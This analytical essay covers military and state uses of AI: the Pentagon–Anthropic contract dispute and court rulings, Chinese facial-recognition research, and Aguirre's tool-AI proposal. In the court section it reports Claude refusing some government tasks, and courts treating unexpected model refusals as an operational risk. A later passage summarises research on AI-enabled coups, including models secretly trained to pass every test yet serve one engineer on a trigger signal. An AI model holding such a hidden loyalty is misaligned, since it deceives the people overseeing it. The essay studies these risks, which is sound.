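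Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI system, began with narrow models. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to find vehicles and people in drone video, because it had far more video than its analysts could watch. After thousands of its employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract. Other companies continued the work. Palantir's Maven Smart System now shows video, satellite images and other intelligence on one screen, where officers can choose targets and assign weapons to them. Adding Claude gave Maven's users a general-purpose model as well.

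Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that, with Maven, about 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps could match a targeting team of roughly 2,000 from the Iraq war. This is the best-known estimate of Maven's effect on staffing, but it compares a unit that was largely training with one fighting a war about two decades earlier, and better communications probably account for some of the difference. The estimate also predates Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security work, which the Pentagon began using in March 2025. It therefore can't be used to tell how many jobs a general-purpose model saves.

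US commanders used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", according to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept.

### What "any lawful use" allows

In an AI strategy memorandum issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

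The clause leaves the supplier with no right under the contract to object to a lawful use, and the government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful. The clause doesn't make anything legal that was illegal before. Defense One (2026) explains that AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to military force in general.

The rest of the memorandum is mostly about speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. He wanted new models in military hands within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles to remove, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials must report how fast they deploy AI, how much staff use it and how it affects missions,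 but the unclassified text includes no requirement to count accidents or mistaken strikes.

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, and that a country that tests for too long could lose soldiers to a faster enemy. That can be true of some systems but not others. Delaying a program that schedules repairs by a month does little harm, and so do most of its mistakes. With a targeting program, both the delay and the mistakes could kill people, so whether more testing is worth the delay depends on how often the program is wrong.

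The Pentagon already had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2023 version doesn't ban them, but it requires realistic tests and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in an urgent case.

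Anthropic's contract was stricter on this point, because it ruled out lethal autonomous warfare. It was also harder for the Pentagon to change, because any change needed Anthropic's consent. A defence secretary can rewrite a directive, and Hegseth's memorandum told officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with his policy.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the negotiations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic's military terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, but not the bans on mass surveillance of Americans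 and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human supervision. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law never anticipated. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy Americans' location records, and an analyst needs ten hours to work out one person's habits and contacts. A thousand analysts working 2,000 hours each could study 200,000 people a year. If a model needs one minute per person, a thousand copies could study all of the roughly 260 million American adults in about six months. The law would be the same in both cases, but a shortage of analysts would no longer limit how many people the agency could study.

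Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. Unlike civilian customers, the Pentagon receives a finished copy of Claude, so the company can't see what officers ask it and can't alter it or switch it off. When Bloomberg asked whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, Amodei said he did not know.

The Pentagon still had some reason to worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led its side of the talks, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. A commander can't wait for permission when a swarm of drones is minutes from a base. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other part in operational decisions. The two sides were still exchanging drafts in March, and could perhaps have removed the need to call by writing the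 emergency exceptions into the contract.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

### From a deadline to a blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that the department needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to use.

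Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that this label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

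The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract with the comment "I think we are very close here". He had just written a memorandum describing Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat.

### OpenAI signs

OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, to allow the use of its models on classified networks. Its spokesman told The Intercept that the agreement rules out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for "high-stakes automated decisions". Those are three stated limits, one more than Anthropic had asked for.

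The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the deal permits any use the government considers legal. Both descriptions could be accurate if, for example, the contract bans only surveillance that is already illegal. That would also explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits and rejected Anthropic's, since OpenAI's wouldn't rule out any lawful use. Outsiders can't check, because the government blacked out an entire section called "System Oversight". The documents for Google and xAI contain no such section.

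One document described models for the Pentagon with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely turn down a request. A government lawyer first confirmed that this document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase. Even if it was a draft, it shows that the Pentagon was concerned about refusals by models other than Claude.

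The contract also provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including in support of combat operations. The engineers might notice a forbidden use that Anthropic could never have seen. But their job is to help the military use the system, and no public document says what they could do if they objected.

In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their AI on classified networks. DW reports that the agreements cover "lawful operational use" and leave out Anthropic.

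### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. It won one case and lost the other.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers sensitive military computer systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security |
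| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Result | The designation, Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic all fell | The second designation stands |

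Together, the rulings leave civilian agencies free to buy Claude and military suppliers free to use it in their other work. But the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government needed to win only once to create risks for everyone involved.

The two laws differ, but the courts also disagreed about the facts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco relied heavily on timing. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and praised its work. Nobody at the Pentagon mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an adversary and lets the secretary exclude a company only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin found no sign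 that officials had considered less intrusive measures, although Amodei had repeatedly offered to help them move to another supplier.

The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon had acted over the contract rather than Anthropic's opinions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users.

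Those refusals are weaker evidence than they appear. Government lawyers in San Francisco relied on a 2025 case in which Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. An unexpected refusal by any supplier's model could still be disastrous during a battle, and tests might not reveal it in advance. The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings people can't fully inspect.

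The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. The appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Neither argument settles how much risk a defence secretary must tolerate, which the appeals court left largely to Hegseth to judge.

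### After the rulings

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court does not seem to have announced a decision on the request by late November.

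Meanwhile, the Pentagon was replacing Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified work off Claude the following month. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions in the court record, but he may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary terms rather than those it offered the Pentagon.

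### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they can't remove Amodei. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military can't plan properly if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. Khlaaf criticizes the Pentagon's plans but also worries about corporations making wartime decisions that are the responsibility of states.

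Anthropic accepts that the military makes operational decisions. In NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Amodei says the exceptions cover "high-level usage areas". A company can also reasonably refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe or wrong, as Google did when it left Maven.

The case for Anthropic's exceptions is stronger on autonomous weapons than on surveillance of Americans. Anthropic trained and tested Claude, so it knows a great deal about when the model fails. Its warning about autonomous weapons is a technical claim that the Pentagon could check, and better models might make the ban unnecessary. How much surveillance Americans should live under is a political question on which an AI company has no special authority. Congress is the obvious body to decide it, but until Congress does, "any lawful use" leaves the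 decision with the officials who want to use the model.

Much of this disagreement would remain even if the Pentagon had bought from another supplier. Lin wrote that it was free to do so, and Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It is harder to say whether the government may also stop other companies from using a supplier that refuses. Hegseth's original order went furthest, since it would have prevented an aircraft maker from using Claude even to write advertisements. Government lawyers later retreated from it and told the court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

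### Why one supplier's refusal had little effect

The Pentagon signed contracts with four companies in 2025, which gave it three alternatives to any one supplier. If one company refuses a use and another accepts, the military can use the other company's model, and only the company that refused loses money. Maven likewise continued after Google left. If all four refused, the Pentagon would have to accept the limits, wait or build its own model. Each company therefore has a reason to sign even if all of them would prefer a limit, much as firms in Gwern's argument adopt agents because they expect their rivals to.

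The designation made refusal far more expensive. Anthropic stood to lose a contract worth at most $200 million, but it estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic could survive that loss, since it raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A small company that depended on defence contractors might not survive similar treatment, which trade associations told Lin their members feared.

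Replacing Claude still took the Pentagon more than six months, and the military reportedly relied on Claude in a war during that time. Hegseth's memorandum would make the next change of supplier easier because it requires AI systems to have parts that the Pentagon can replace without the main contractor's help. This requirement protects the military from a supplier that fails or raises its prices, but it also weakens any supplier that wants to impose conditions.

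A supplier is in a stronger position when it can do something no other supplier can. In April, while the government was defending its blacklist in court, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

A law that bound every supplier and every defence secretary would end this competition over terms, and elected representatives would have chosen the limits.

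### Who could say no, before and after

Before the dispute, Anthropic could forbid two uses of Claude but couldn't detect or stop them. Its real power was to complain, sue or withhold the next model. Withholding the next model mattered most, because the military wanted every new model within a month. Anthropic has now lost that power over the Pentagon's work, and its competitors have seen how using it can hurt a company.

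Employees have also lost some influence. In 2018, protests by Google employees led the company to leave Maven. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March 2026. Both companies still signed agreements for classified work.

Courts can still restrain the government. Lin's ruling stopped it from driving Anthropic out of civilian agencies and contractors' private business. But the ruling concerned how the government had treated a company and did not address what the military may do with AI. The appeals court was reluctant to interfere even with the military's choice of supplier, and in April refused to suspend the designation, partly because the country was at war.

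People inside the armed forces provide the remaining checks. Officers can refuse an unlawful order, lawyers can object to a target, and the reviewers of autonomous weapons can reject a design. Hegseth's memorandum doesn't abolish these checks, but it presses officials to move quickly and lets the new board waive rules that Congress has not written into law. Maven could weaken the checks further, because if 20 people can do the work of 2,000, far fewer people see a doubtful target before a commander approves it. Anthropic's two exceptions would not have changed that.

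## Facial recognition bought by Chinese local governments

Anthropic could object to how the Pentagon used Claude because few companies offered anything comparable. Police buying facial recognition software have many more suppliers to choose from. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) identifies 7,837 Chinese companies in this market, yet argues that the technology has strengthened the state. If that is right, narrow AI does not necessarily keep power dispersed, even when many companies sell it.

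They describe a cycle with three links. Local governments buy facial recognition after unrest, the technology helps them suppress later unrest, and the contracts help suppliers develop better products. The researchers tested each link separately.

### Does unrest lead police to buy?

To measure unrest, the researchers used GDELT, a project whose software extracts events from news reports, and counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between facial recognition firms and the police or other security bodies. One city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

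The researchers followed 344 prefectures, administrative areas usually made up of a city and its surroundings. They compared each prefecture with itself over time, after removing changes that affected the whole country. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures vary), security purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. By the study's averages, that means about 18 more incidents were followed by about 0.7 more contracts. A typical quarter had 2.4 incidents and 1.7 contracts per prefecture, so unrest explains only a small part of the buying.

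Purchases hardly rose before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, which suggests that police were reacting. But a fast-growing city might have both more protests and a richer police force. To rule this out, the researchers used the weather. If a thunderstorm keeps protesters at home in one city and not in another, the difference in unrest has little to do with either city's budget or politics. The researchers used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations of weather conditions that best predicted unrest, then measured how purchases responded only to the unrest that the weather predicted.

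This gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38. However, the procedure divides the data at random, and when the researchers repeated it with 100 different divisions, the middle estimate was 0.24, which is probably more reliable.

The weather method is also the weak point in the evidence for this link. Weather alone did not strongly predict unrest, so the researchers combined it with whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China on the same day. Their result holds only if those combinations affected police purchases solely through local unrest. The contracts also don't state why police bought the software, but police bought many more high-resolution cameras after unrest too, which suggests they meant to use it.

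### Do the purchases weaken later unrest?

Beraja and colleagues studied weather that tends to bring people onto the streets, and asked if it caused less unrest where security agencies had already bought more facial recognition software. Simply comparing places with more and less of the software would make it look useless or even harmful, because police buy it where they expect trouble.

The table converts their results into the number of extra incidents per quarter when the weather becomes one standard deviation more favourable to unrest.

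| What the prefecture has more of | Rise in incidents with an average amount | Rise with one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition bought by security agencies | 17 | 13 |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | 17 | 17 |
| Security agencies' facial recognition and cameras together | 17 | 6 |

In the second row, software in hospitals and schools made no clear difference to unrest. If well-run or technically advanced local governments simply had less unrest, that software should have appeared to help too. The first row's result also held when the researchers accounted for police hiring. Cameras without the software did not reduce unrest, which fits the idea that identifying people matters more than filming them.

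These figures describe how prefectures responded to weather that makes unrest more likely. The effect on total unrest was much smaller. Averaged over all weather, the same equation implies only about 0.15 fewer incidents a quarter, and the researchers could not distinguish that reduction from zero once they added all their controls. Facial recognition seems to have limited surges in unrest more than it lowered the usual level.

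A second weakness is that the software was not assigned at random. Police who bought more of it might also have recruited informants, arrested organisers or discouraged reporters, and the effects of those measures would then look like effects of the software. The researchers argue that censorship does not explain their results because they found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. But a camera can identify someone at a march much more easily than someone who makes a demand in writing, so similar effects on both could mean that wider repression also contributed.

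### Do the contracts make suppliers more innovative?

The researchers classed a security contract as politically motivated if the prefecture that issued it had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after its first such contract, a firm had registered about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of the additional products were clearly for commercial customers and between three and four were for governments.

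A firm might do well after any government contract, because it gains money and contacts. So the researchers compared these police suppliers with firms whose first contract came from a different kind of public body in an equally restless place. The police suppliers still produced about ten more products. When the researchers also adjusted for firm size and contract value, the gap fell to four and was no longer statistically significant. They consider this adjustment too strict, because police work helps firms partly by giving them valuable contracts. When they used unrest predicted from the weather, the adjusted gap was again about four, but this time statistically significant.

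Counting products is a crude way to measure innovation. The researchers acknowledge that most of these products are small advances, although the results hardly changed when they counted only new products and major upgrades. They also used software to infer the customer from each product's description, and its labels matched those of human judges 72% of the time.

Firms without contracts did not seem to suffer. Some released more commercial software, perhaps because they learned from the police suppliers. But the study covers only facial recognition, so it would miss engineers who left medical imaging or robotics to work on surveillance. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) raises the broader concern that censorship and control may discourage creative research even while surveillance supplies the data for it.

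Even if all three links hold, the cycle need not keep accelerating. If facial recognition prevents unrest, it also removes one reason to buy more. But security purchases rose steadily from 2013, so police must have had other reasons to buy, such as ordinary crime or national surveillance programmes. Suppliers also didn't need politically motivated contracts to gain, because security contracts issued in calm places led to nearly as much commercial software.

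### Police footage as a subsidy

Police work gives suppliers data as well as income. Developers of facial recognition need video of the same faces from many angles, which street cameras collect. A firm that trains a model on police footage to follow a person from one camera to the next can then adapt it for a shopping centre that wants to track customers between shops. The police have paid for the original work and supplied training data that a competitor without a contract may be unable to buy.

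Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tried to measure the value of this material. They compared firms by whether their first police contract came from a prefecture with many or few surveillance cameras per person. Over three years, the firms with access to more cameras released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, equal to 20% of their earlier output, and 2.9 more government products.

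Most of the commercial growth did not depend on extra data. Firms in prefectures with few cameras also released nearly six more commercial products after their contracts, so the extra data accounts for roughly a quarter of the gain in prefectures with many cameras. The researchers could not see what data each firm received, so they inferred it from the number of cameras. Firms with data-rich contracts were older and had already produced more software than the other firms, although the two groups had been growing at similar rates.

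The bidding is separate evidence that firms valued the data. More of them competed for the data-rich contracts, and they offered to do the work for less, in effect accepting the footage in place of part of their fee.

This subsidy gives the state influence over a market with thousands of suppliers. About 1,100 of the 7,837 firms won at least one contract from a security agency. A firm that objected to tracking demonstrators would lose the contract and the footage, and another could take its place. Ukraine's defence ministry has similar influence over drone companies through its combat footage.

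### Why recognising faces was enough

Facial recognition can pick out people on a police list from the faces passing a city's cameras, though it can't read a leaflet, follow a conversation or judge whether a crowd is angry. Searching that many faces by eye was impractical for police. If the cameras recorded a million faces a day and an officer spent five seconds checking each one against a list of known protesters, the work would take about 174 officers on eight-hour shifts, and none of them could remember a long list.

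Software can compare every face with the list. If it wrongly matches one face in 10,000, it will produce about 100 false alerts a day. If it also correctly recognises 20 people on the list that day, only one alert in six will be right. But an officer who needs two minutes to check each alert could get through all 120 in four hours, so the software can replace almost all of the watchers even if it makes many mistakes.

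Beraja and colleagues found a similar change in recruitment. A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This suggests that the software was replacing some kinds of police work and creating others, though the evidence covers only new recruits, not the total size of the force.

Police still have to act on what the software finds, and an officer told to visit an organiser, question a student or make an arrest could refuse. But with the software, a commander may need fewer officers to cooperate. Dispersing 5,000 people in a square takes hundreds of officers, who may sympathise with the crowd or fear it. If police know who organised the last protest, a few officers can visit ten people at home before the next one. Some people may stay away even without a police visit because they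 expect the cameras to recognise them.

So a narrow model that can do only one kind of police work can still weaken one of the oldest limits on rulers, their need for other people's cooperation. As with drone guidance, narrowness doesn't limit the choice of targets, since police can use the same software to look for a lost child or a dissident.

A general-purpose language model could take over more of the remaining work. The contracts in *AI-tocracy* end in 2019, before such models were widely available, so the study can't show whether police have gained from them. The most obvious use would be desk work after a match, when an officer may need to read earlier reports, messages and travel records to decide whether a person matters. A language model could summarise these in seconds. Censors could use one to find criticism that avoids forbidden words. In both cases the state would need fewer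 people who understand what they are reading, and those people are the most likely to object to the work. But the state would depend on a supplier that could refuse to serve it, unless it ran an open model on its own computers.

### Buyers in other countries

Success with Chinese police also seems to have helped firms sell abroad. *AI-tocracy* finds that firms with politically motivated security contracts were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contracts came from other public bodies. The effect is large because only about 1% of firms with such contracts exported at all. But the estimate therefore depends on very few exporters, and it gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries.

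*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Compared with its exports of other advanced technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, a pattern not found in American exports.

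Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy facial recognition from China in years of unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, and they did not buy more of other advanced technologies from China in those years. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a Quartz article about one such customer, Uganda, whose government used Huawei's facial recognition to crack down on dissent after protests. Uganda was also exploring links between the system and its tax and immigration departments, which would let the government use the same narrow model to pressure people in many more ways.

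Elections tended to become less free and fair in the countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest, but this doesn't show that the systems were responsible. A government determined to hold on to power may buy cameras, harass the opposition and control the press at the same time, and would probably do the other two without the cameras. The researchers also relied largely on company announcements and news reports, and knew the value of only about 5% of the deals, so the number of deals may be a poor measure of how much surveillance each country bought.

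### Is China a special case?

When its local governments bought facial recognition, China already had a large police force, a national identity card system and generous subsidies for AI companies. A government without good photographs of its citizens, or enough police to follow up the matches, would get much less from the same software. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression.

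The Chinese evidence also concerns local unrest, because the researchers left out events on a national scale. A protest in one city is easier to contain than a movement that spreads across the country. Their main analysis excludes contracts signed by provincial and central governments too. In Xinjiang, where surveillance is especially intensive, the provincial government issued almost 40% of the AI security contracts. The study is therefore a better guide to everyday policing than to China's harshest repression.

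Democracies also buy this technology. Among the 100 largest economies, the average mature democracy had 18 deals to import surveillance AI, compared with between eight and nine for the average autocracy or weak democracy, partly because democracies are richer. Beraja and colleagues found no decline in the quality of elections in mature democracies that bought from China. Courts, opposition parties and a free press may have limited how governments used the systems. But the researchers measured whether elections were fair and peaceful, and a country could hold fair elections while its police used facial recognition to keep people away from demonstrations.

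## The proposal to permit only tool AI

Facial recognition can do much of the work of watching a crowd, but police still need officers to question the people it identifies. More general AI could take over far more of a government's work. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments let companies build powerful AI tools but stop them from building AI that could replace people at almost any intellectual job. He fears that people would lose control of such AI, and argues that it would concentrate power even if it obeyed its owners.

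### What Aguirre would forbid

Aguirre judges an AI system by its autonomy, its generality and its intelligence, meaning how well it does its tasks compared with human experts. With suitable precautions, he accepts systems that are strong in one or two of these, such as a self-driving car or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins but takes no action. His "Tool AI" is therefore broader than AI that informs or assists a person, since it includes narrow agents and even a general assistant of modest ability.

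| Strong in | Example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Siri | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | AlphaFold | No requirements | Possibly an approved safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough), depending on its use |
| Two | MuZero, which mastered several games without being told the rules | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
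| All three | None in early 2025 | Approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off-switch nobody can remove |
| Any model above the computing limits | None in early 2025 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A developer could in principle get a licence for a system with all three properties. But Aguirre argues that nobody yet knows how to give the necessary guarantee, so for now the rule would work as a ban.

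The computing limits are a backstop. No model could use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total or run at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, and developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ in total or 10¹⁸ a second. Aguirre estimates that about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips reach the reporting threshold for speed. Reaching the speed cap would take roughly 100,000, which would use up the total allowance in about four months. A small model's total would include the operations used by any larger model it was distilled from, so a developer couldn't escape the limit by selling a compact copy.

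Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 needed about 10²⁰ operations a second to solve puzzles as quickly as a person, so the speed limit would have kept it to roughly human speed. But AI keeps getting more efficient. In image recognition, the computing needed for a given result has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year. If general models improved at that rate, one that needed 10²⁷ operations today would need only about 10²⁵ in five years, and regulators would have to cut the limit a hundredfold to block it. Aguirre accepts that the limits may have to fall, and that computing may eventually stop being a useful measure.

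Liability could take effect sooner than regulation. American law normally requires a victim to show that a company was at fault. Under Aguirre's proposal, everyone responsible for a system with all three properties would be liable for the harm it caused, even if they had been careful. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence, and criminal penalties in the worst cases. The ordinary rules would apply if the developer showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or reliably controllable.

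Suppose an agent would save a firm $2 million a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing $300 million of harm. If victims could prove fault in only one case in ten, the firm would expect to pay $300,000 a year and would use the agent. If it had to pay for any harm, regardless of fault, it would expect to pay $3 million and would not use it. The same rule would bind its competitors, so it would lose less by holding back. But a firm worth only $50 million can't pay more than that, so its expected cost would fall to $500,000 and it would use the agent. Liability therefore works badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay, and Aguirre relies on licensing and the computing limits for those cases.

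The permitted tools would still support a large industry. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4. Developers could give a model some general training and spend the rest of their budget on making it superhuman in one field, or connect several limited systems in ways that people can inspect, as Drexler proposed. Aguirre accepts that some cures for diseases would come later. RAND's simulations suggest that the economic cost could also be large. He replies that people could still build AGI once they knew how to do it safely, whereas they might never recover from a disaster.

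### Why rulers need other people

Aguirre does not set out his argument about power step by step, but it can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rulers and owners need many people's cooperation.
2. General agents could replace those people.
3. Tools would still need people to use them.
4. Permitting only tools would therefore keep power dispersed.

He doesn't think tools alone would be enough. He calls stopping AGI the first step and would add publicly owned AI, payment for the people whose data trains it, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first.

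History partly supports the claim about cooperation. Carvalho argues that owners of capital, skilled workers and labourers have always depended on each other. When industrialisation brought upheaval and the threat of revolution, rich countries responded with pensions, unemployment insurance, and public education and health care. He fears that elites who no longer needed workers or soldiers would have reason to undo such reforms, though he presents this as an unlikely worst case. Being needed has never guaranteed people a say, because a ruler can often manage with a loyal minority, though even that minority can refuse to cooperate.

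Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* how AI could remove this obstacle. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They identify heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects as most likely to attempt a coup, even in an established democracy.

One danger is an AI workforce that obeys a single leader. Today, a president who wants to close parliament by force needs soldiers to carry out the order and civil servants to keep the government running afterwards. If AI systems did both jobs and answered only to the president, no one else would have to agree to the plan.

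The AI could also have a secret loyalty. An engineer might train a model to behave normally in every test but serve the engineer when given a certain signal. If an army then used thousands of copies, its commanders could lose control of their forces without ever knowing of the risk beforehand.

Even if the models had no hidden loyalty, a few people inside a company or government might have sole access to the strongest ones. They could use the models' expert planning, persuasion and hacking to increase their power gradually until a coup became possible. A ban on general agents would help less against this, because a model that only gave advice could still be a great advantage to people who had it to themselves.

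There is no case of such a coup to study. Seizing a country also takes physical force, so AI confined to computers would still depend on soldiers unless drones or robots could replace them. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing the strongest systems among several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If those safeguards worked, agents could replace many people without making a coup much easier, and the case for permitting only tool AI would be weaker.

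### Tools can centralise control too

Tools still need people, but this may protect those people less than it seems to. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge belongs to people on the spot, who can't easily put it into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter prepared for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reply that AI can turn more of this knowledge into data that a head office can copy, and that it lets the head office analyse far more data at once.

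Their model describes a company with a headquarters and several local managers, such as a chain of cafés. Managers put more effort into cafés they control, but headquarters can coordinate the cafés it has the capacity to analyse. Once headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge, and if the cafés are alike, central control is more efficient whenever

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

N is the number of cafés and K is the number headquarters can analyse. λ is how many times more productive extra effort becomes when headquarters runs the cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's value a manager could get without headquarters. In a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, λ has to be about 6 to meet the condition if headquarters can analyse only 20 cafés, but 1.2 is enough if AI lets it analyse all 100.

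Neither change requires an agent. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. People still did all the work, but the company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said a manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

A shop manager who follows such a plan can still walk out, just as an officer can ignore a match from facial recognition software. But the company can replace her more easily than a manager whose local knowledge it needs. She may also know too little about the plan to notice when it is wrong. Tools can therefore reduce the effect of any one person's refusal, even while a leader still depends on people in general.

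Most of the early evidence for centralisation concerns shops and older information technology. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and managers there came to decide what each store would stock. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. The four largest retailers' market share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. In other industries, firms that invested heavily in information technology have also grown larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

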